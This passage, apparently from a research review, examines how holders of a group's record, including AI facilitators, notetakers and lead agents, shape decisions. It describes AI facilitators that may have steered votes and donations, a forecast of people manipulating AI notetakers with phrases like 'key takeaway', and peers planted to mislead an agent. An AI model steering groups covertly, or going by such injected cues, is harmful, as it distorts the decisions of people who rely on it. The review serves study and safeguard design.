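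A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. In the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. The facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. When new messages appeared, GPT-5 scored the helpfulness of each of these options from 0 to 100, and the software intervened only if the best one scored above 70. The facilitator had access to a candidate's ratings only if somebody had mentioned them.

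| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts about A that came up (of six) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups unanimous for A | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Groups unanimous for B or C | 8 of 46 | 11 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Groups that did not agree | 23 of 46 | 9 of 46 | 8 of 46 |

Facilitation raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. But a group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so it could also fail by not agreeing. The last two rows of the table, derived from the paper's odds ratios, suggest that the facilitators mainly helped groups agree. Of the groups that agreed, 65% chose A without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one.

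The extra agreement was far from random, though. In each facilitated condition, 14 or 15 more groups agreed than in the condition without a facilitator, and 11 more agreed on A. If the extra groups had picked a candidate blindly, about five would be expected to choose A.

Better sharing of facts explains only part of this. The shared facilitator brought out more private facts about A. Groups with private facilitators did just as well, although their increase in shared facts was small enough to be chance. Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end of the discussion to favour A. When no more than one member had seen enough, the group still chose A unanimously in 6 of 28 cases without a facilitator, 15 of 33 with private facilitators and 10 of 23 with a shared one. At least two people in each of those unanimous groups voted for A without having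 seen enough evidence to favour it. They may have trusted the colleague whose facts pointed to A, or the facilitator's messages may have persuaded them.

The facilitator had ways to steer groups, but the study did not measure whether it did. It was instructed not to comment on which attributes mattered most. But when it argued against a consensus, it had to name a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing that one. If a group was settling on C, for example, the facilitator had to decide whether to argue for A or B. In groups with a shared facilitator, 76% of participants saw a message arguing against a consensus. A test of steering would check whether the candidates the facilitator named won more often than those it passed over.

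Its summaries could also have steered groups. They listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, the count that determined the right answer. If a group had discussed only the public facts, an accurate summary would have shown C ahead, with two exceptional ratings to one each for A and B.

Unlike an ordinary note-taker, the shared facilitator also had instructions listing which attributes each member alone could see, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person for a missing fact. An AI following Ana's committee would not know to ask Ben about late jobs.

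### More facts, same decision

An earlier experiment found that facilitation increased sharing without improving decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but the full set favoured Eldoron. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to "act as a scoreboard" of pros and cons.

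Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Each of the five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The human facilitators had no detectable effect on how many facts groups mentioned. They wrote about nine words per message, compared with 79 for GPT-4o, and were much less likely to call on a member by name.

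Yet only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. A lack of facts no longer explained the result, because 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron if they had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned. Their choices were almost twice as strongly related to what they said about Myloria as to what they said about Eldoron.

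The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the different results. Alsobay and colleagues' participants all started with the same wrong favourite, and GPT-4o had no instruction to challenge it. In the hiring task, the members began divided and one of them had good reason to favour the right candidate. The hiring task also had an explicit rule for the right answer, so a running count of exceptional ratings was more useful there than a list of pros and cons. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o. Finally, Alsobay and colleagues defined the group's decision as the city most members reported, so a facilitator could not raise the success rate just by turning a two-to-one majority into a unanimous vote.

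Alsobay and colleagues asked members how much they had felt able to influence the decision, and the answers were similar in all conditions. But people can feel influential while a facilitator is influencing them. The researchers have published the transcripts and every request to the model and its response, so somebody could check whether groups moved towards the cities whose strengths GPT-4o had listed.

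### Where the money went

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared what groups chose with and without a facilitator. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and then each member proposed a split. The proposals determined where $7,200 of real donations went, and groups that agreed more closely had more say. In the main experiment, 225 groups each completed one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems such as premature agreement and mostly asked questions. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

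Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but both affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points smaller with the summarising facilitator than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points smaller with the questioning one. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals and made them sound more official, which may have made one member's number the starting point for the whole group. But the questioning facilitator produced the larger shift, so summarising is probably not the whole explanation.

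Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. Still, the difference they found was too clear to dismiss for that reason alone. It is harder to say whether the facilitator had too much influence, since there is no right way to divide money between charities. A facilitator that gets people to explain their views could change their minds for good reasons. But this facilitator had no evidence of its own about the charities, so if it moved money just by repeating a number, it had more influence than it should have.

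Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, even though members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. In a smaller experiment comparing three models as facilitators, GPT-5 mini wrote 85% of the words in its groups' discussions, so anyone who later relied on those transcripts would mostly be reading the facilitator's words.

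### Writing the group's opinion for it

A model can also write a group's position and leave the members to approve it. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what remains unsolved.

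Each member first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what that member wrote. The software treats these predictions as votes and picks a winner by a ranked-choice method. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

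The members never talk to one another and learn what the others think only through the statements, while the machine reads everything. The Habermas Machine therefore has more control over what its group knows than Ana has over what her colleagues know, because they attended the meeting that she has the transcript of.

The 2023 experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

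The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, presumably because people who disagreed with a statement had more to criticise. The researchers also tested whether biases in the statements affected how participants' own opinions changed, and found no relationship. This is the closest the work on group statements comes to testing for steering. The result is reassuring, but the groups had at most five members.

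Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system could still be unfair. If three members of a group of five would prefer draft X and two would prefer draft Y, but the second model misreads one of X's supporters, Y wins by three to two and the group may never see X. Such errors are more likely for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The first model can also make the outcome unfair, because a point it leaves out of every draft cannot win. The original system ensured only that the drafts were not identical.

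*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes two replies from 2025 that question the goal itself. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that every choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in an assumption about what discussion is for. The paper adds that people should be able to trace how a statement represents their contribution and to contest it. On Ana's committee, an agreed statement that the cheapest bidder is "acceptable with suitable guarantees" might please everyone but leave Ben unable to tell whether his warning had influenced it.

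Larger groups would make this harder. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 tables of ten people. The machine would merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then merge the results. Suppose one resident in ten objects to a plan. If each table has one objector and every table's statement leaves out a lone objection, 100 people's objections disappear before any statements are merged. If the same people filled ten tables, ten of the statements would carry their objection. The machine gives minorities extra weight after criticism, which would help prevent such losses.

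An AI's record of a discussion may lack the opinions of people who distrust AI, because they may choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical about AI.

### Whose words survive in a summary

Ordinary AI summaries tend to give minority opinions less weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, each with 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States. The writers also said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. All the models represented those who expected disagreement less well than they represented the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for the tariff question and about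 0.02 for the AI question.

Part of the gap may be fair, since a summary of 1,000 opinions must give rare ones less space. The scores also came from a model trained on human ratings, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of about 0.48). But people who described themselves as being in the minority often held common opinions and sounded unsure of them, and the researchers suggest that this hesitant wording made their opinions easier to overlook. Human minute-takers similarly tend to drop hedges.

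Speaking order can also affect how well an AI summary represents a speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They used another model to extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared this with the original speech. Two smaller models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, left out many of the people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, while speaking order had little effect on GPT-5's summaries.

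Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change this bias, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced it. With Phi-4, this method revealed that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, another bias that the omissions had hidden. The Claude models showed the same political bias and represented speeches in English more faithfully than those in other languages.

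None of these models had a stake in the debate, and no colleague was at fault when some politicians lost out. If an AI took notes in Ana's place, it might leave out that the second bidder was late on a previous job, simply because Ben mentioned this halfway through the meeting. The committee might then forget it.

### Meeting notes at work

AI note-taking is already in wide use. Parker's *Transcribing trust* lists several tools that British public bodies use to transcribe and summarise conversations, including Justice Transcribe, the commercial product Magic Notes, and Minute, a government tool for councils. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a trial of Minute with 25 councils.

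Evidence about errors in AI transcription tools comes mostly from users' accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils. Almost all said the tools helped them in their work, but they disagreed about how accurate the tools were and how much checking they needed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Councils mainly evaluated the tools' efficiency. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, also reports that many of the social workers said they saved time. None of this evidence gives an error rate, and social workers who don't check the notes won't know how many errors the notes contain.

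CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a social worker whose tool might refer to "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was talking about their parents fighting. Mistakes like that are easy to spot. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model writing a summary can correct some transcription errors and some mistakes about who was speaking. But a wrong correction could replace obvious nonsense with a plausible sentence that a busy reader would be less likely to question.

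AI notes should be compared with the notes people would otherwise have. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* suggests that AI tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own. But Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, quoted by CARE, argues that writing notes helps social workers make sense of what they have heard. If so, a social worker who relies on AI notes could understand the case less well, even if the record is better.

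Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect some people to tailor their remarks to an AI notetaker rather than to their colleagues. Someone could use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings of a typical summary, keep the point short and repeat it, and make it early in the meeting or when the topic changes. For example, as the committee moves on to the next bidder, Ben could say that the main takeaway is that the cheapest bidder is unreliable. The notes might then present this as a conclusion of the meeting, even if nobody had agreed with him.

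This is a forecast, and Evron and Schneier give no example from a real meeting. The results from the European Parliament make it plausible that timing would work on some models, though perhaps not on GPT-5. Repetition works with human note-takers too, as the business executives' written lists showed. With AI, though, everyone who uses the same software has the same notetaker, so a trick that works in one meeting should work in many others.

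In Evron and Schneier's scenario, holding the record would matter less than knowing how to get things into it. Even if everyone had equal access to the notes, a member who understood the note-taking software could still shape what everybody read.

### One agent with the plan

Many teams of AI agents are designed so that the agent that keeps the record also steers the work. A lead agent receives the request, writes a plan, keeps the notes and gives tasks to helper agents. Each helper starts with an empty context window, reads the lead's instructions and sends back a report. The lead's influence is therefore a problem only when its record is wrong or it relies on that record too much.

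Suppose Ana is a lead agent, and the committee has told her it can spend £60,000 on the roof. Her notes still contain an earlier limit of £40,000. She asks three helpers to examine one bidder each and reject any that costs too much. All three do their work correctly, but two reject good bidders the committee could afford. A human colleague might have remembered that the limit had changed, but the helpers know only what Ana has told them.

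Adding helpers does not protect against this kind of mistake. If three helpers answer the same question and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three faithfully follow the same instructions, and those instructions are wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong 10% of the time.

Ana may then take their agreement as confirmation. Ko and colleagues misled a deciding agent by planting several peers that argued for a wrong answer. A lead agent could accidentally create much the same situation by sending a false assumption to several helpers and getting it back in several reports.

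Omissions can spread in the same way. If repeated summarising removes an instruction from the lead's notes, such as the ban on calling the production database in Du's example, every helper the lead starts afterwards will lack it too and will have no older record to find it in.

One advantage of starting fresh is that helpers can't copy one another's answers if they never read them. Agents in a debate do copy one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the lead gives the helpers neutral instructions and access to the original evidence, their agreement should therefore be stronger evidence than agreement at the end of a debate, although copies of the same model may still make the same mistakes.

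A helper may also find evidence that the lead's notes are wrong. If one of Ana's helpers finds the committee's message about the £60,000, Ana has to choose between the helper's report and her own notes. Ni and Zou found that one model was far less likely to change its answer under pressure from its peers when it could see its own earlier answer. In that experiment the earlier answer was correct, so keeping it was right. A lead agent that relied as heavily on mistaken notes could reject the report that would have corrected them.

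## Designs for shared records that limit the holder's influence

A lead agent's mistaken notes do the most damage when nobody else can read them, so an obvious safeguard is to share them. But sharing limits only the power to read a record, not the power to write it or to be believed. Researchers tested most of the available safeguards for some other purpose, such as accuracy or privacy:

| Power | Safeguard | Evidence |
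|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everyone may have a record | Tested on this problem, in jury trials |
| Reading | Shared workspaces, access rules | Tested for another purpose |
| Writing | Logs of who wrote what, a controller that seeks missing facts | Tested for another purpose |
| Writing | A scribe without a vote, rotation, two separate records, members' approval | Proposed, with indirect evidence |
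| Writing | A place for dissent | Mostly proposed |
| Being believed | Anonymity, traceable changes of mind, instructions to resist pressure | Tested for another purpose |
| Being believed | Private votes first, links to sources | Partly tested, for another purpose |

### Who can read it

The simplest design gives every member the full record before the meeting. The closest test is Heuer and Penrod's research on juries, which found no undue influence when every juror could take notes. It did not test giving notes to only one juror. The design takes little compute for AI agents, since four agents reading a 20,000-token transcript use 80,000 tokens in all. People may not bother to read the record, and if Ana is the only one who does, she keeps her advantage.

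Software engineers have a stricter version called a blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026), which uses one to write computer programs, describes it as a structured workspace through which agents interact instead of messaging one another. They post hypotheses, constraints and partial results that any agent can build on. In the system described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no memories of their own, because all their messages are on the board. When messages contradict each other, a conflict-resolving agent names the agents involved, who discuss the contradiction and each post a new message.

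Agents in this system don't need to rely on each other's private notes. But a "cleaner" agent manages what stays on the board, partly to save tokens, which gives it much the same power as a minute-taker. The rules for settling conflicts can also favour some agents. In sample code from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the entry with the higher confidence wins, so an agent that claims to be 95% sure would overrule a correct agent that is 80% sure.

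Access rules, by contrast, deliberately create record holders by letting an organisation decide which agents may read which notes, usually for privacy. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such rules on their own live service, MemClaw. Each note has a scope, such as one agent, one team or the whole organisation, and the software should check the reader's identity against it before returning the note.

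The researchers set up four teams of six agents, planted secret notes and had every agent search for every secret. The searches returned the note in 72 of the 164 cases where they should not have, and missed it in 4 of the 28 where they should have found it. A separate test of 80 searches from outside a team found no leaks. An agent that had the identifier of another team's note could also open the note directly, although the agent's credentials should have prevented this. The operators fixed that fault the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed.

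Both kinds of error affect influence. A leak gives one agent information that the others don't know it has, and a missed result leaves an agent arguing without a fact it was entitled to use.

### Who writes it

A scribe who has no vote has less reason to slant the notes, so a group could appoint someone who takes no part in the decision. But such a scribe may still favour somebody, as Smith's minutes favoured the president.

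A group could also rotate the note-taking. Suppose that writing the notes raises a member's chance of getting their way from 25% to 40% and lowers each of the other three members' chances to 20%. Over four meetings with a different writer each time, each member's chance averages 25%. But each decision is still as skewed as before, so rotation doesn't help with a decision made only once, such as the choice of a roofer by Ana's committee.

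Two people can write separate notes, which the group then compares. If each leaves out 30% of the facts and their omissions are unrelated, only 9% are missing from both. But writers tend to omit the same things, as McCone and Bundy did. If their omissions have a correlation of 0.5, about 20% of the facts are missing from both, and comparing the notes would not reveal them. Two copies of the same language model may well share even more omissions. This design also doubles the writing and adds the work of settling differences.

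Members can approve the notes before anyone relies on them. This review catches a mistake only if some member remembers what was said and cares enough to correct it, so it won't catch an omission that suits everyone. Members can also use the review to make their own part look better, as Bundy may have done.

An append-only log makes such changes visible. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry, so a correction is a new entry with its own author, date and link to the old one. MemClaw has some of these features. To test them, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four notes about invented computer faults, each running from the first observation to the check that a repair had worked. They traced each chain back from its last note and found that every link and every recorded writer was correct.

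MemClaw handled contradictions less well. When two conflicting notes both reached the store, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it had rejected 206 of the 400 notes in this test, mostly because a filter classified them as duplicates. Some were duplicates, since the test reused a lot of wording, but others were real contradictions. These can look like duplicates because "the deadline is Monday" and "the deadline is Friday" are almost the same sentence. If Ana wrote first, such a filter could keep out Ben's correction, and the log would show no dispute.

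MemClaw also lets highly trusted users transfer a note to another agent. The transfer changes the field the researchers used to identify a note's writer, so Ana's words could appear under Ben's name. Even a perfect log shows only where a claim came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026), another design for shared memory, uses each note's history to decide what an agent may retrieve and act on, but does not treat that history as proof that the note is true.

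### Finding what nobody has mentioned

None of these designs helps with a fact that never comes up. *Consilience*, released in August 2026, adds a controller that looks for missing evidence while the agents are still talking. It repeats these steps:

1. Every agent privately reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The software measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated something.
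3. The controller proposes one of four actions: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for a new fact, or bring in a quiet agent.
4. A fixed rule picks the speaker. Challenges and clarifications go to the agent furthest from the group's average opinion. Requests for facts go to the one that has spoken least.
5. The software tries out all four actions from the same point in the discussion. It keeps the proposed one unless another would have left the group much better off, and adds only that message to the transcript.

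"Better off" here means a better score on the measures from the second step, among others. One of these gives a warning when the group agrees too early. If the average probability of the leading option, $p^*$, is above 70% early in the discussion and the last message scored below 0.3 for new evidence, $G$, the warning is

$$P = p^*(1-G)$$

If 80% is on the cheapest bidder and the score for new evidence is 0.1, the warning is 0.72, which counts against staying on the current course.

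Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best version of the controller, which used fixed thresholds, led groups to the right answer 83% of the time. With a language model in the same role, the figure was 80%. Groups whose agents simply took turns did so 26% of the time, and agents that had all the facts but no discussion were right 70% of the time. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy the most.

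Nearly all of the controller's scores are multiples of 1/45, but the benchmark has 65 tasks, so the groups being compared probably did not work on exactly the same tasks. Asking the quietest agent for something new could also mislead the group when private facts can be decoys, as in CrossProfile.

The method also needs many model calls. With four agents, trying out four actions takes at least 20 calls (four draft messages and sixteen reports of opinion) to add a single message. The paper offers a statistical guarantee that the controller's proposal will usually score close to the best available action, looking one step ahead, but this does not guarantee a right answer. A controller would also take over deciding who speaks, so some of Ana's influence would pass to whoever wrote its rules.

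### A place for dissent

After a member raises an objection, someone has to keep it in the record. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents lose critical facts and variety of opinion as they converge. The paper proposes a shared ledger of evidence, a list of caveats and a check before the group declares a consensus, but leaves testing them to future work.

*EJAI* (2026) describes a tool for public disputes over data centres in which two AI personas receive the same evidence and the second responds to the first. The software then puts their exchange in a table that shows the disagreement and links each position to the evidence. A committee could record disagreements in its minutes the same way, though this might give a weak objection as much space as a strong one.

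Recorded disagreement can also improve the final decision, though not by much so far. In the debates studied in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents split two to one on 39% of questions, and the lone agent was right in about a quarter of those cases. A classifier trained on features of the debate logs chose when to follow the lone agent. It overturned the majority 48 times and was right to do so 39 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Correct choices every time would have raised it by 10 points. A language model given the same task lowered accuracy.

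### Whose word counts

Under the Oklahoma court's model instruction, jurors should not weigh a fellow juror's views by whether that person took notes. A group can remove some such cues instead of asking its members to ignore them.

One way to limit the holder's influence is to have each member write down a preference, with reasons, before anyone opens the record. The holder then can't shape the others' first opinions, and the group can later compare its decision with what each member originally wanted. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) adds a second step in which agents read one another's public comments, guess what the others privately think, and then see their peers' actual private decisions before making a final choice.

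Collecting private votes early is better than trying to reconstruct them later. Ni and Zou found signs of an agent's original reasoning inside the model even while the agent was repeating the majority's answer. But when a coordinator ordered every agent to state a particular answer, those signs became much weaker in Qwen3.5-4B and almost vanished in the other three models.

Private votes help only if members would otherwise hide their opinions. Mansuri and colleagues made agents from four models state their private answers openly. This increased the gain from discussion only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave much the same answers in public and in private. Telling agents to answer honestly is a simpler remedy and reduced withholding, whereas telling them to value cohesion increased it. With people, an early vote could also do harm, because someone who has just written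 down a preference may read the transcript looking for support for it.

Another cue is the name on a message. In an ordinary debate, the prompt tells each agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and shuffled the answers. They model an agent's belief as points spread over the options. When the agent disagrees with a peer, its chance of adopting the peer's answer minus its chance of keeping its own is

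$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total points}}$$

The $\alpha$ terms are the points each answer already had, and the $w$ terms are the points the agent adds because of who gave the answer. Suppose Ben's own answer has three points and Ana's has one. If he adds four to hers and one to his own, he follows her 56% of the time. If he can't tell whose answer is whose and adds one to each, he follows her 33% of the time.

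The labels made agents more likely to follow a peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted a disagreeing peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without. Removing the labels made it 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to replace its own wrong answer with a peer's right one. Yet removing them hardly changed the groups' accuracy in these experiments.

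Anonymity also hides expertise. Without labels, agents followed a peer a third less often, whether its role was doctor or general assistant. Hiding the roles did no harm here, because the two did about equally well alone. In Ana's case, anonymity can work only after everyone has access to last week's transcript, because if only she can quote it, her quotations will identify her.

People may also dislike having an AI relay their objections. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" whose view was in the minority. In one condition, the junior could privately send an objection to an AI, which reworded it and posted it among its own counterarguments. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI posted only its own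 counterarguments, the atmosphere improved.

A link from each claim to its source lets members judge the claim without relying on whoever made it. When Ana writes that the bidder offered a warranty, Ben can open the passage and check. Parks and Cowlin's experiment suggests that this would help a member who is the only one to know a fact. But a reader who never opens the link may trust the claim just because it looks like a quotation, as happened with Hu and Qu's models. The link should lead to the passage rather than to a list of names, since removing attribution tags sometimes improved decisions and sometimes made them worse. Links also don't prevent Ana from quoting accurately but selectively.

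### Tracing a change of mind

Even with links, nobody can tell from a transcript whether Ben changed his mind because of Ana's evidence or because of her standing. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that makes this traceable in simulated debates. It maintains each agent's position on one proposition outside the language model:

1. A language model splits each incoming message into claims for or against the proposition.
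2. A model scores the strength of each claim from 0 to 1. If two claims on the same side are very similar, only the stronger one counts.
3. The software stores each claim with its score and the role of whoever made it, and archives the ones that no longer count.
4. A formula turns the claims that count into a position between −1 (against) and +1 (for).
5. The agent writes its reply from this position, some of the stored claims and the recent conversation.

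The formula in the fourth step is

$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1+s_i\gamma_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1$$

where $p_i$ is +1 for a supporting claim and −1 for an opposing one, and $s_i$ is its strength. The weight $\gamma_i$ is the agent's "anchoring" for the arguments it started with and its "uptake" for later ones. Suppose Ben starts with two arguments for the cheapest bidder, each with a strength of 0.8, and has an anchoring of 0.5. His position is 0.32. Ana then reads out the remark about leaking roofs, which has a strength of 0.9, and with an uptake of 0.8 he moves to 0.07. If she repeated the remark and it counted twice, he would be at −0.20 and against the bidder. The second step prevents this.

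The two settings work as intended. In 15-round debates that started at about +0.93, GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. The system is less successful at predicting people's opinions. Given the first opinions of 2,495 participants in online discussions and the messages they had received, it predicted their final opinions with a typical error of 0.466 on the same scale, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. It did much better with the 542 people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, but they could be identified only from their final opinions.

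The Belief Engine was built for simulations, and using it to supervise a real panel would raise new problems. If two members independently saw the same roof leak, their claims would probably count as one, although the second should add some weight. A model trained on people's ratings of arguments supplies many of the strength scores, so a well-written claim might count for more than a true one. Because the software imposes the position on the agent, the audit shows how the formula's result changed but not how the language model would have responded by itself. All the experiments also treated discussions as having only two sides.

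### The price of resisting influence

Telling agents to stand firm may keep them from yielding too easily to Ana, but it can also make them less likely to accept a correction. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed this trade-off in August in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They asked 23 open-weight models questions, first without peers and then after several scripted peers had all given the same answer. They measured *resistance*, which is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity*, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers are right.

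The researchers tested six methods. The table shows how five of them changed the two rates on general-knowledge questions, in percentage points:

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a devil's advocate with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Giving the model a more independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Asking it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
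| Asking it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Asking it to reason through the question first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Except for reasoning first, every method increased resistance but reduced receptivity. Reflection, for example, helps on balance only if, when a model disagrees with its peers, it is right about twice as often as it is wrong. The third method was designed to avoid this trade-off but did not. A model given only its own answer and its peers' answers cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

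Reasoning can give a model a basis for checking the majority's answer. In subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, reasoning beforehand raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no detectable difference in subjects that depend on recall. This may explain why Mansuri and colleagues found that switching reasoning off made discussion more useful in hidden profiles. An agent can't work out a hidden profile from its own share of the facts, so reasoning alone gives it little to check the majority against.

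A transcript could provide that check. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up would raise both rates, but they have not tested this. If they are right, letting Ben open the transcript himself is better than making him suspicious of Ana, because the transcript would let him reject her mistakes and still accept her corrections.

### Redesigning a four-agent panel

Suppose that all four members of the committee are AI agents. Ana alone can read last week's transcript. She also writes the notes, answers questions about them and votes. Last week Ben warned that the second bidder had been late on a previous job, and Ana's notes leave this out. The panel could change its record in six steps:

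| Change | Power it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent submits a private vote and all the facts it knows before the transcript opens | Ana can't shape the others' first opinions | Agents may look for support for their own votes |
| Every agent can search the transcript | Ana no longer decides alone which passages come up, and Ben can find his warning | Agents that don't search, and facts that nobody mentioned |
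| Two extra agents without votes write separate notes, and the panel settles any differences | Ana no longer chooses what the notes contain | Omissions that both writers share, and the instructions they both follow |
| Corrections become new entries in a log | Nobody can change the notes unnoticed | False entries that nobody disputes |
| Claims carry a link to the transcript instead of a name | Ana gains no credit from her former role | Selective quotation and persuasive writing, while real expertise is harder to see |
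| The final notes include the losing arguments and the private votes | A majority can't erase Ben's objection | A majority can still outvote him |

Token use would be modest. Six agents would read the transcript instead of one, using about 120,000 tokens, plus whatever they need for votes, notes and settling differences.

Whoever sets up the panel keeps a good deal of power. That person writes the scribes' instructions, chooses the search software and decides when the discussion ends. If they tell the scribes to record only prices and dates, both scribes may leave out the leaking roofs.

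A software panel, unlike a human committee, can also test the notes' influence by deciding twice from the same starting point, once with each scribe's notes and without access to the transcript. If the panel chooses a different bidder with each set of notes, and does so again when the runs are repeated, the decision depends on which notes it reads, and somebody should go back to the transcript before signing a contract.
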